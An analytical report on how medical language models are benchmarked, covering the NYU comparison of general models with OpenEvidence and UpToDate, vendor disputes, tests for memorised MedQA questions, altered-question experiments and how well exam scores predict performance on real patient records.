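*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), was the first independent comparison with numerical scores. The researchers, most of them at NYU Langone Health, compared the two clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 randomly chosen MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a test in which a language model grades free-text answers against criteria from doctors. The clinical tools had no interface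 for automatic testing, so the researchers entered every question by hand.

On MedQA, GPT-5 scored 96.2%, Gemini 94.6% and Claude 91.4%, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. GPT-5 and Gemini scored significantly higher than both clinical tools, but Claude did not score significantly higher than either. The three models averaged 94.1% and the two tools 89.0%, a difference that was just short of significant (P = 0.056). With so few systems in each group, the test of that difference had little power.

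The general models had a larger lead on HealthBench, averaging 91.7% against 74.8% for the clinical tools. As a group, they scored significantly higher on completeness, communication and awareness of context. Vishwanath and colleagues report no such group difference in accuracy, so much of the lead may have come from fuller and clearer answers. But the clinical tools also did significantly worse on prompts about emergency referrals, where an incomplete answer could be dangerous.

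A revised study, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. It tested newer general models and added a third stage, because peer reviewers had objected that general models might have trained on the public benchmarks. This stage used 100 anonymised queries that doctors at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. The researchers also included the AI summaries in Google Search, because doctors routinely see them. The table gives the results Dennstädt reported in *Medicine*.

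| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google Search AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence is three questions out of 500, far too few to rank one above the other. The gap between general-purpose and specialized clinical models is clearer on the doctors' queries. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general-purpose models did better on most individual queries as well as on average.

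The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between the systems, but their written comments often mentioned incomplete content and omissions relevant to safety in the answers from OpenEvidence and Google. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Refusing may be sensible when a tool finds no reliable source, but the doctor still has to look for the answer elsewhere.

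The clinical tools' MedQA scores are identical in the preprint and the final study. This suggests that the researchers reused the tools' answers from autumn 2025 and replaced only the general models with newer versions. If so, the general models in the final comparison had several extra months of development. That advantage would not explain the whole result, since the 2025 general models also scored higher than the clinical tools.

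### The vendors' replies and the opposing studies

OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the study. It objected, among other things, that general models had already seen the public benchmark questions and their answers (contamination), and that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes the company's example of an answer that scored 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. OpenEvidence also pointed out that the researchers had added the doctors' queries only after peer review.

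Contamination is a serious objection to the MedQA results, but it does not apply to the doctors' queries because they were not public. Adding those queries in response to reviewers strengthened the study. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, found the test on these queries among its most compelling parts. But she also thought physicians' overall ratings favour general models because those models write more fluently.

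Wolters Kluwer criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, said that language models used as graders tend to give higher scores to answers from related models. This is a reasonable concern about the preprint's HealthBench results, because OpenAI made the benchmark, the grader and the winning model. However, the grader also scored Google's and Anthropic's models above the clinical tools. The final study used a panel of three models as graders.

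Darwin Research, a market research firm, reports that Wolters Kluwer cited a test of UpToDate on more than 1,600 clinical queries. That is a much larger sample, but Wolters Kluwer was testing its own product.

OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for automatic access to its system to power a competing product at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. The preprint's disclosures include Oermann's consulting work for Google, whose model came first in two of the three stages of the final study.

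Three days after the study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes the resulting preprint, led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco. Physicians compared answers to more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence's users and rated OpenEvidence above three general models on all five measures, including accuracy and the quality of sources. The company supplied the questions, helped develop and carry out the data collection, and paid the physicians.

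The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. The NYU queries were mostly short and came from doctors using a version of GPT, while the questions in Feng's study were much longer and came from doctors who had chosen OpenEvidence. In both studies, the kind of tool the doctors had already been using came out ahead. Feng also named the evaluation scheme as a possible cause, and a scheme that rewards good sources will favour a tool built to cite them.

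A third comparison, NOHARM, also favoured the clinical tools. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network tested how often systems made severe errors on questions from real consultations with specialists. Palmer gives severe error rates of 2.9% to 5.4% for four clinical tools and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the clinical tools were not statistically significant, but Doximity, which sells an AI assistant to hospitals, still advertised that it had beaten OpenEvidence. AMBOSS says it ranked first on NOHARM, perhaps in a different version of the results.

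OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, that a rigorous study would not allow AI systems to ask for "re-tests". He also noted that NOHARM had not been peer reviewed, but neither had Feng's study, which favoured OpenEvidence. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would give researchers automatic access only for tests without multiple-choice benchmarks. Within about two months, the company was promoting Darwin by citing its perfect score on MedQA and its results on NOHARM.

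None of these studies measured whether patients did better. The rankings are also out of date, since OpenEvidence has replaced the model behind its main service and the general models have newer versions. A hospital choosing between the products could learn more by collecting a few hundred questions from its own doctors, putting them to the current version of each product, and having physicians rate the answers without knowing which product gave them. The doctors who supply the questions should include users of both kinds of tool, or the choice of questions could again decide the result.

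## Memorised questions, revealing answer options and altered wording

OpenEvidence's complaint that general models had already seen the MedQA questions could apply to any model, because the questions are public. A model can pick the right option by working through the case, by remembering the question, or by noticing that the other options look wrong. All three earn the same point, but remembering a question bank is little help with a new patient, and there are no longer four options to choose from. Researchers have tried to distinguish these ways of answering by testing what models remember, withholding the options and altering the questions.

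### How much memorised questions can add

Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the test items together with their answers, and answers a share *a* of the remaining items correctly. Its score is

S = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

If a model has memorised 30% of the items and its true accuracy is 85%, it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.895, a gain of 4.5 points from contamination. The same amount of memorising would raise the score of a weaker model, with a true accuracy of 60%, by 12 points to 72%. The measured gap between the two models would then be 17.5 points instead of 25.

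The formula can also be used to calculate a model's true accuracy from its score and the share of items it has memorised. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test scored 94.7% on MedQA-USMLE. If such a model had memorised 30% of the items, its true accuracy would be 92.4%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would need to have memorised nearly three quarters of the test to get the same score. Moderate contamination therefore can't turn a poor model into one that scores 95%, but it could easily change the order of the leading models, which are often less than a point apart. A model that has memorised the answer key will also repeat the mistakes in it.

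### MELD, a test for memorised text

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the models' output. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) introduced a method called MELD, short for Memorization Effects Levenshtein Detector. The tester shows the model the first half of a question and asks it to write the rest. A program compares the result with the real second half using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. If the hidden half has 200 characters and the model's version needs 10 changes, the similarity is about 95%. A model could hardly reach that figure by guessing on a long vignette, which includes details such as the patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory values.

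*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 had memorised exam questions. The model reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test, with 99% overlap in 17% of attempts, but never reached 50% overlap on official USMLE practice material. The paper concludes that GPT-4 probably had not trained on the USMLE material, partly because it was behind a paywall. The paywall argument doesn't extend to MedQA, whose questions came from public websites. A follow-up paper, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), acknowledges that concerns about contamination remain.

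MELD has high precision but unknown recall, so a close match is strong evidence that the model memorised the text, but the absence of a match is weak evidence that it did not. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model trained on a benchmark. If MELD detects only one in five of the models that did, a negative result lowers that probability to 44%.

Nobody knows MELD's real detection rate, but there is evidence that tests of this kind can miss a lot. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, examined models that their developers or the researchers had fine-tuned on the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA. A test of word-for-word recall would have barely detected this training. Given the start of a MedQA item, Med-Llama-3-8B reproduced 30 tokens in a row in 4.2% of cases, compared with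 3.1% for a general Llama 3 model of the same size. For Meditron-7B, the figure was 3.8%, the same as for a general Llama 2 model.

The researchers found clearer traces of memorisation when they removed an answer option and asked the model to supply it. Med-Llama-3-8B restored the exact option in 15.0% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the general model. But some options are easy to guess. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B restored 14.2% of options before any fine-tuning on MedQA and 18.8% afterwards, so fine-tuning added only 4.6 percentage points.

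Easily guessed text can also make MELD scores misleadingly high. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied MELD to questions from eight medical datasets. OpenAI's models had a median similarity of 20% to 25%, while DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3-70B and some other open models scored much higher. Some reproduced questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark with medical sections, with over 95% of the characters correct. But the researchers checked high scores on MedMCQA by hand and attributed some of them to standard medical phrases.

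*EarlyDx* (2026) controls for stock phrases by comparing a model's continuation of a radiology report with both the real ending and text from an unrelated report. It counts only the extra similarity to the real ending as evidence of memorisation. But the paper notes that no outside test can exclude training that shaped a model's behaviour without leaving word-for-word recall. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) adds that MELD can miss paraphrased questions. The paper's own version of MELD compares a model's answer with the question the model has just read, so a low score gives little information about what the model was trained on.

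In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation with multiple-choice items that asked models to tell the original wording of an exam question from several altered versions. The spring 2026 exams were too recent to have been in the training data, yet their estimated contamination ranged from about 5% to 24% across six models. The estimates for 2015 and 2020 were similar. The method evidently finds some contamination where there is none, so a moderate estimate for an older exam is weak evidence that models had memorised it.

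They also searched the web for 194 questions from a 2023 exam for medical graduates. The best-matching page contained the question in 169 cases but the correct answer in only 36, often because a preparation site hid it behind a paywall. A model may therefore have seen a question without its answer. Accuracy on the English versions of the exams was not visibly lower for recent years than for older ones. This is better evidence against heavy contamination than the quiz.

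### Reconstructing a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested models' memory by showing them only the four answer options and asking them to write the question. They gave all 14 models this task, using 2,576 questions from MedQA-USMLE, MedMCQA and MedBullets (303 US exam-preparation cases posted since April 2022), but the paper's averages cover only 12 of the models. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the models tested, judged whether each reconstructed question tested the same thing as the original.

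Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 9.3%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. This looks at first like evidence that the models had memorised questions.

But a good student can often work out a question from its options. Someone who saw *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, syphilis and tuberculosis might guess that the question concerned white blood cells in the urine and a negative culture. Several checks in the paper's supplement favour this explanation. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that the models could have inferred 107 of them from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither rater found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question. The lack of such details is fairly weak evidence, because the models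 were prompted not to invent patient details and may therefore also have left out details they remembered.

The researchers then gave the models the first half of 180 questions and asked them to complete each one, once with the name of the dataset and once without. Naming the dataset should help a model that has memorised it, but the average overlap with the real ending was 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without. Of the 2,160 completions with the name, only ten matched the real ending nearly word for word.

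When different models were compared on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than those that could not. The 7.4-point difference therefore seems to arise mainly because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

Even if Qwen 3.7 Plus had memorised every question it reconstructed, the effect on its score would be small. It answered 89.6% of all 2,576 questions correctly and 88.0% of those it could not reconstruct. Some of the questions it could not reconstruct may still have been memorised, since a model could remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

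### The same questions without options

Options help even a solver who knows nothing. If a solver knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives the standard correction for guessing:

*k* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75

A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers, and a score of 25% to knowing none. The best system's 2020 score of 36.7% falls to 16%. The correction matters less for high scores, since 94.7% becomes 93%.

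This correction assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. But people and models can often rule out some options. Someone who can always eliminate two wrong options, then guesses, gets about half of the unknown questions right.

Nananukul and Kejriwal measured the total effect of the answer options by asking the same questions without them. The models answered in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer meant the same as the one in the key. Across the three datasets, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The table shows the results for MedQA-USMLE.

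| Model | With four options (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Without options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 93 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 93 | 70.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0 | 89 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 | 89 | 55.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8 | 85 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 57 | 35.1 |
| Average of 12 models | 88.0 | 84 | 59.3 |

Blind guessing explains only four points of the average drop of nearly 29. Assuming the models could still answer the questions they got right without options, they must have got about 71% of the questions they couldn't answer without options right once they saw them. Blind guessing would give 25%, and guessing between two options would give 50%. The options evidently help models recognise answers they would not have produced themselves.

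Removing the answer options also changes the ranking. Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, beats Mistral Large 3 by three points with the options and trails it by ten without them. The two models specialised for medicine lost the most over the three datasets, 40.0 points for MedGemma 4B and 37.6 for MedGemma 27B. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but two models from one company are weak evidence for this.

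Some of the drop has nothing to do with medical knowledge. Many exam questions have a single best answer only because the options leave out other good ones. For the 67-year-old smoker whose correct option was an abdominal ultrasound, a model that suggested a CT scan for lung cancer would be giving good advice, but its answer would not match the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a veterinarian review 50 of the judge's decisions, and the veterinarian agreed with 49. This supports the judge's accuracy in comparing answers with the key, but the review didn't measure how many rejected answers were medically acceptable.

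Lasik and colleagues examined this problem with six medical experts, who graded models' answers to open questions. The experts discarded 167 of 1,200 items as poor or outdated. They usually accepted answers based on a different but valid reading of a question, while AI judges usually rejected them. On the 743 usable items, though, the AI judge accepted more answers than the experts did (270 versus 220), partly because it missed mistakes in unnecessary extra text.

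The models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test may also have reasoned less when they had no options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with options and about 530 without, counting the prompt. But switching off its reasoning mode lowered its multiple-choice score by about three points, so shorter reasoning probably explains only part of its 37-point drop across the three datasets.

A doctor who asks a model what could be causing a patient's symptoms does not give it a list of answers to choose from. GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 76.5% without answer options is therefore a better guide to that use than its 94.7% with them, even though the lower score probably understates its accuracy.

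### Replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions of these 68 questions.

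| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The figures come from the paper's table, but its text matches the three drops to Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently, so the order of those models is uncertain.

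Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. Llama-3.3-70B missed more than half of the altered questions, which suggests that it often chose the most familiar-looking option even when that option was wrong. A similar error could do harm when a doctor asks a model to choose among three suspected diagnoses and none of them fits.

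However, the altered version requires the solver to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, not just to find the one that fits best. Options for a "best next step" are often better or worse rather than right or wrong. If the right answer was to reassure the patient and the remaining options are tests, a cautious doctor might order a test instead of choosing "none". After the replacement, 32 questions failed the clinician's check and were not usable.

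Since "None of the other answers" is correct on all 68 altered questions, a program that always chose it would score 100% without reading the case. A model that has learned that this option is rarely right would do badly for an equally superficial reason. The researchers could have measured a bias for or against this option by adding it as a wrong answer to some of the questions.

The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all six answered the same questions. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B grew from 12 points on the original questions to 41 on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. Each drop is uncertain because there were only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's drop equals six questions.

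### Altered questions from Polish medical exams

Lasik and colleagues applied a similar replacement, along with three other changes, to a much larger collection. They gathered 38,431 five-option questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, some in official English versions. They could alter 68% of the questions, and they tested 21 models on the original and altered versions.

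Some exam questions list numbered statements and then offer combinations of them as options. One question about the complications of chemotherapy has the options "1,2", "all of the above", "1,3", "2 only" and "3 only". A student who knows that statement 3 is false can discard three options, leaving "1,2" and "2 only". If the student also knows that statement 1 is true, they can choose "1,2" without judging statement 2. The altered version has no combinations, and the model must list every true statement. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, as with the triples in CMeIE.

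Another group of questions had an option such as "answers A and B are correct". The researchers removed these options and asked the model to select every right answer. In a third group, they replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct". The table shows two models' results for these changes on the English version of the exam for medical graduates.

| Change | Qwen3.5-122B, before and after (%) | Llama-3.3-70B, before and after (%) |
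|---|---|---|
| List every true statement | 83.5, 63.0 | 77.2, 48.6 |
| Select every right answer | 82.1, 51.2 | 69.8, 58.0 |
| "None of the answers is correct" | 89.0, 57.0 | 82.6, 14.1 |

Across all the exams, these changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B, the best model overall, by about 28 points in English and 31 in Polish. The fourth change removed the answer options, and the model then answered 63% of the questions correctly, according to an AI judge.

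Llama-3.3-70B's 14.1% is below the 20% expected from random guessing, so the model was avoiding "none". MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, did the opposite on the Polish version of the same exam, where its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 61.0% after the replacement because it chose "none" far too readily. On the English version, its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. Replacing the right answer can hardly have improved the model's medical knowledge, so this part of the test measures how readily a model chooses "none" as well as its medical knowledge.

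Lasik and colleagues selected and altered the questions automatically and do not describe a clinician's check like the one in Bedi's study. Some of their "none" questions may therefore still have had a defensible answer among the other options. They also told the models to give only the answer, without reasoning. Since the reasoning models had the smallest drops in Bedi's test, Qwen3.5-122B might have done better if it had been allowed to reason.

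A harmless-looking example in the instructions can affect the score. An earlier version of this benchmark included the example "Correct answer is B" to show models how to format their answers. When Lasik and colleagues removed it and, where possible, restricted the output to permitted answers, Meditron3-70B's average on the unaltered exams rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. PLLuM-70B rose from 39.4% to 57.1% and overtook Bielik-11B, which hardly changed. Qwen3.5-122B, the best model, stayed within a point of its previous score. Some of the old results were far below chance, such as Qwen3.5-9B's 2.4% on one English exam, so the scoring program had probably failed to read many of the answers.

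### Removing and changing images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on questions that combine a short case with a medical image. The results do not apply directly to MedQA, which has no images, but they help explain how a model can answer when essential information is missing.

When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Some cases contain enough written information for a doctor to identify the disease without the image, so correct answers without images don't alone prove that the model was cheating.

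Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that the image was necessary. Many of these consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among five options should give 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image. The next table shows how its accuracy changed when the researchers altered the options.

| Change to the options | With image (%) | Without image (%) |
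|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Put in a different order | 70.9 | 32.0 |
| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 71.7 | 42.9 |
| All four wrong options replaced by unrelated ones | 90.9 | 20.0 |

In the last row, where the wrong options came from unrelated questions, GPT-5 did no better than chance without the image. The original wrong options must therefore have given it a clue, which seems to account for much of its advantage. Question writers usually choose wrong options that resemble the right answer, so the option that has most in common with the others is a good guess. The model may also have remembered some combinations of options from its training. With the image, unrelated options made the question easier because few of them could match the picture.

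The paper reports that models change their answers after trivial alterations, but the evidence is much weaker when the image is present. Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy by six points without the image and raised it by almost five with it. With 175 questions, either difference could easily be due to chance. A model that has to guess because the image is missing will also naturally be less consistent than one that has it.

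The scoring also penalised models for declining to answer when the image was missing. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, but refusing would be much safer than guessing if a patient's scan had failed to load. A model that chose "Unknown" without the image also lost the point, even though it was right that it could not know. The paper reports that adding "Unknown" helped every model, but its results show o3's score without the image falling from 37.7% to 34.3%.

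In the most demanding test, the researchers replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that had learned to associate the question with its original answer would fail in this way. But the new images may have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The written case also still described the original patient, and if it hinted at the old diagnosis, a doctor might have hesitated too.

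### Newer models and human comparisons

Changes to the wording of text cases have had mixed effects on newer models. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. When contradictions were added to 40 cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five cases where the other three models kept theirs. But all four models were stable when deciding which problem was more urgent, changing only about 5% of their answers under altered wording, so a single robustness score would hide the difference between the two tests.

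Stronger models seem to depend less on the multiple-choice format. GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, lost 24 points over Nananukul and Kejriwal's three datasets without answer options, the smallest drop of any model they tested. Each company's larger model outscored its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without them. The gap widens partly because of a ceiling effect, since two models that both score over 90% can't be far apart.

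Neither of the studies that replaced the right answer with "none" included a leading commercial model from 2026. Bedi's models date from 2025 or earlier, and Lasik and colleagues left out the most expensive models because of their cost. The drops of 30 points or more that these studies found may therefore not apply to current systems.

None of these studies had doctors or students answer the altered questions under the same conditions, which is a more serious gap. People also tend to find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall one, and they too might hesitate to choose "none". The clinician in Bedi's study confirmed that the altered questions had a right answer but did not take the test.

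A fair comparison would give one group of doctors the original version of each question and another group the altered version. If the doctors' accuracy fell by 10 points and a model's by 38, the extra 28 points would be good evidence that the model relied more on the format than the doctors did. If both fell by 38, the altered questions would be harder.

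## Whether scores predict performance on real patient records

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hospital choosing a model cannot rely on MedQA scores to predict how well the model will do with actual patients. The review covered 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but only 45% to 69% on tests modelled on clinical practice.

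This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores come from different models and were calculated in different ways. The 60% reported for HealthBench, for example, is a share of the points in doctors' grading criteria, while the 70% for MedAgentBench is a share of tasks completed in a simulated records system.

Exam scores can predict which model will do best on patient records even if every model scores lower on the records than on the exam. Suppose three models score 95%, 90% and 80% on MedQA and 60%, 50% and 30% on patient records. A hospital that picked the model with the highest exam score would still get the best one for its records. If the record scores were instead 30%, 60% and 50%, the hospital would get the worst one. Researchers have to test the same models on both tasks to tell these situations apart.

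### Criterion, content and construct validity

Psychologists have long asked what test scores predict. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl distinguished three ways of judging whether a test measures what it should. Alaa and colleagues illustrate these with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire about symptoms of depression.

Criterion validity is how well scores predict an outside result. For example, researchers have compared teenagers' answers to a questionnaire with diagnoses made at about the same time, and have checked whether answers to its question about suicide predicted later attempts. For MedQA, a suitable outside result would be a model's accuracy in diagnosing real patients.

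Content validity is how well a test's items cover its subject. A 1982 review found that a depression questionnaire covered six of the nine official criteria well and two partially, but left out agitation. A medical exam could leave out long-term care and still predict some results quite well.

Construct validity, in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, concerns traits that nobody can measure directly. A valid test's scores should agree with other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). If MedQA measures medical knowledge in particular, its ranking of models should be closer to the rankings from other medical tests than to those from arithmetic or programming tests.

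In 1989, Samuel Messick argued that all such evidence bears on whether a particular interpretation of the scores is justified. On this view, the same MedQA score can be good evidence that a model knows which microbe causes a disease but poor evidence that it can care for patients on a ward. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five kinds of evidence in this tradition. One concerns whether test-takers reach their answers by the expected mental steps. Researchers were checking this when they removed MedQA's answer options.

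Many benchmarks have only face validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as looking like a suitable measure. A licensing exam looks like a suitable test for a medical model, but researchers still need to check whether its scores predict performance on real patient records.

### Matching MedQA questions to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues checked MedQA's criterion validity with records from a large academic medical centre. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and converted it to a standard code. They searched for about ten progress notes that mentioned the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where the doctor writes what is wrong and what to do about it. They then removed the plan and gave the model the exam question again, with the note in place of the vignette.

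Their main measure, α, is the chance that a model is right about a matched record if it was right about the MedQA question:

α = P(right on the record | right on MedQA)

If criterion validity were perfect, α would approach 1. They found that α was only slightly higher than each model's overall accuracy on the records, and concluded that a correct MedQA answer does not strongly predict success on similar real cases.

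The published figures allow a better comparison, between records matched to questions a model got right and records matched to questions it got wrong. Let *p* be the model's accuracy on MedQA, *r* its overall accuracy on the records, and β its accuracy on records matched to questions it got wrong. If all the figures cover the same items, then

*r* = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β

and therefore

β = (*r* − *p*α)/(1 − *p*)

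For PMY MedLlama, a medically adapted version of Llama, this gives (0.36 − 0.75 × 0.45)/0.25 = 0.09. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | MedQA (*p*) | Records (*r*) | Records after a right MedQA answer (α) | Records after a wrong MedQA answer (β) | Highest possible α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
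| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

PMY MedLlama was five times as likely to be right about a patient record if it had answered the matching MedQA question correctly as it was if it had answered incorrectly. Its accuracy after an incorrect answer is uncertain because the published figures are rounded, but it would still lie between about 5% and 13%. For five of the seven models, accuracy on the records differed by 17 percentage points or more depending on whether the model had answered the matching question correctly. For the other two, GPT-4 and Chimera Llama, the MedQA answer was a weak predictor of whether the model would be right about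 the record.

Comparing α with overall accuracy, *r*, hides this, because *r* is weighted mostly toward α when a model gets most MedQA questions right. The formula above rearranges to α − *r* = (1 − *p*)(α − β), so PMY MedLlama's 36-point difference between α and β shrinks to nine points between α and *r*.

α could not have approached 1 for these models, because *p*α cannot exceed *r*, which limits α to *r*/*p*. For PMY MedLlama, the limit was 0.48 and its α was 0.45. A low α can therefore simply mean that the records were hard.

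The link between questions and records may still have little to do with medical knowledge. According to the paper's appendix, the models saw the original answer options along with each note, although the main text suggests that the lack of options in real clinical work helps explain the lower scores. If the models did see the options, one that favored a particular option regardless of the patient would tend to get both the question and the note right, or both wrong. PMY MedLlama's β of 0.09 is far below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, which is consistent with the model often repeating its original mistake.

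The matching was also crude. A note matched to the question about *Chlamydia trachomatis* might describe someone who had finished treatment and come back for a check-up, so asking for the cause of the symptoms would make no sense. Removing only the plan left the doctor's assessment in place, so some notes may have named the diagnosis. A question whose answer is a test, such as an abdominal ultrasound, fits neither category. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and suggest that clinicians help define when a question and a patient are similar.

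GPT-4's result is especially hard to interpret because it often gave no answer about the records, and the paper doesn't report how often. If GPT-4 had declined 40% of the time and this counted as an error, it would have been right on 47% of the records it did answer, about the same as Llama 3's 48%. Declining may have been reasonable when the question didn't fit the note.

Alaa and colleagues write that GPT-4 ranked first on MedQA while Llama 3 did better on patient records, but in their table PMY MedLlama leads on MedQA, with 0.75 to GPT-4's 0.71. The mistake doesn't affect their main point, because PMY MedLlama also did worse than Llama 3 on the records.

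Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relationship to −1 for reversed order. For these seven models it is about −0.04, or 0.12 without GPT-4. With so few models, the true relationship could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that results on individual questions helped predict performance on the matched records, but almost no evidence on whether a hospital could use MedQA scores to pick the best model.

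### What the exam questions leave out

Alaa and colleagues assessed MedQA's content validity by using software that recognises medical terms to count the distinct concepts in its vignettes and in hospital notes. The notes contained far more. Question writers include little beyond what the question needs, whereas a real note may list old operations, normal test results and several other illnesses. A model that can find the decisive facts in a vignette may miss them in a real note.

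They also had a language model sort the MedQA questions, 100 inpatient notes and 100 outpatient notes into 15 kinds of task. MedQA had a larger share of diagnosis tasks than the notes did, and a smaller share of treatment tasks. Part of this difference is probably because the notes were progress notes, many of which doctors write after making the diagnosis. Notes from an emergency department might look more like MedQA.

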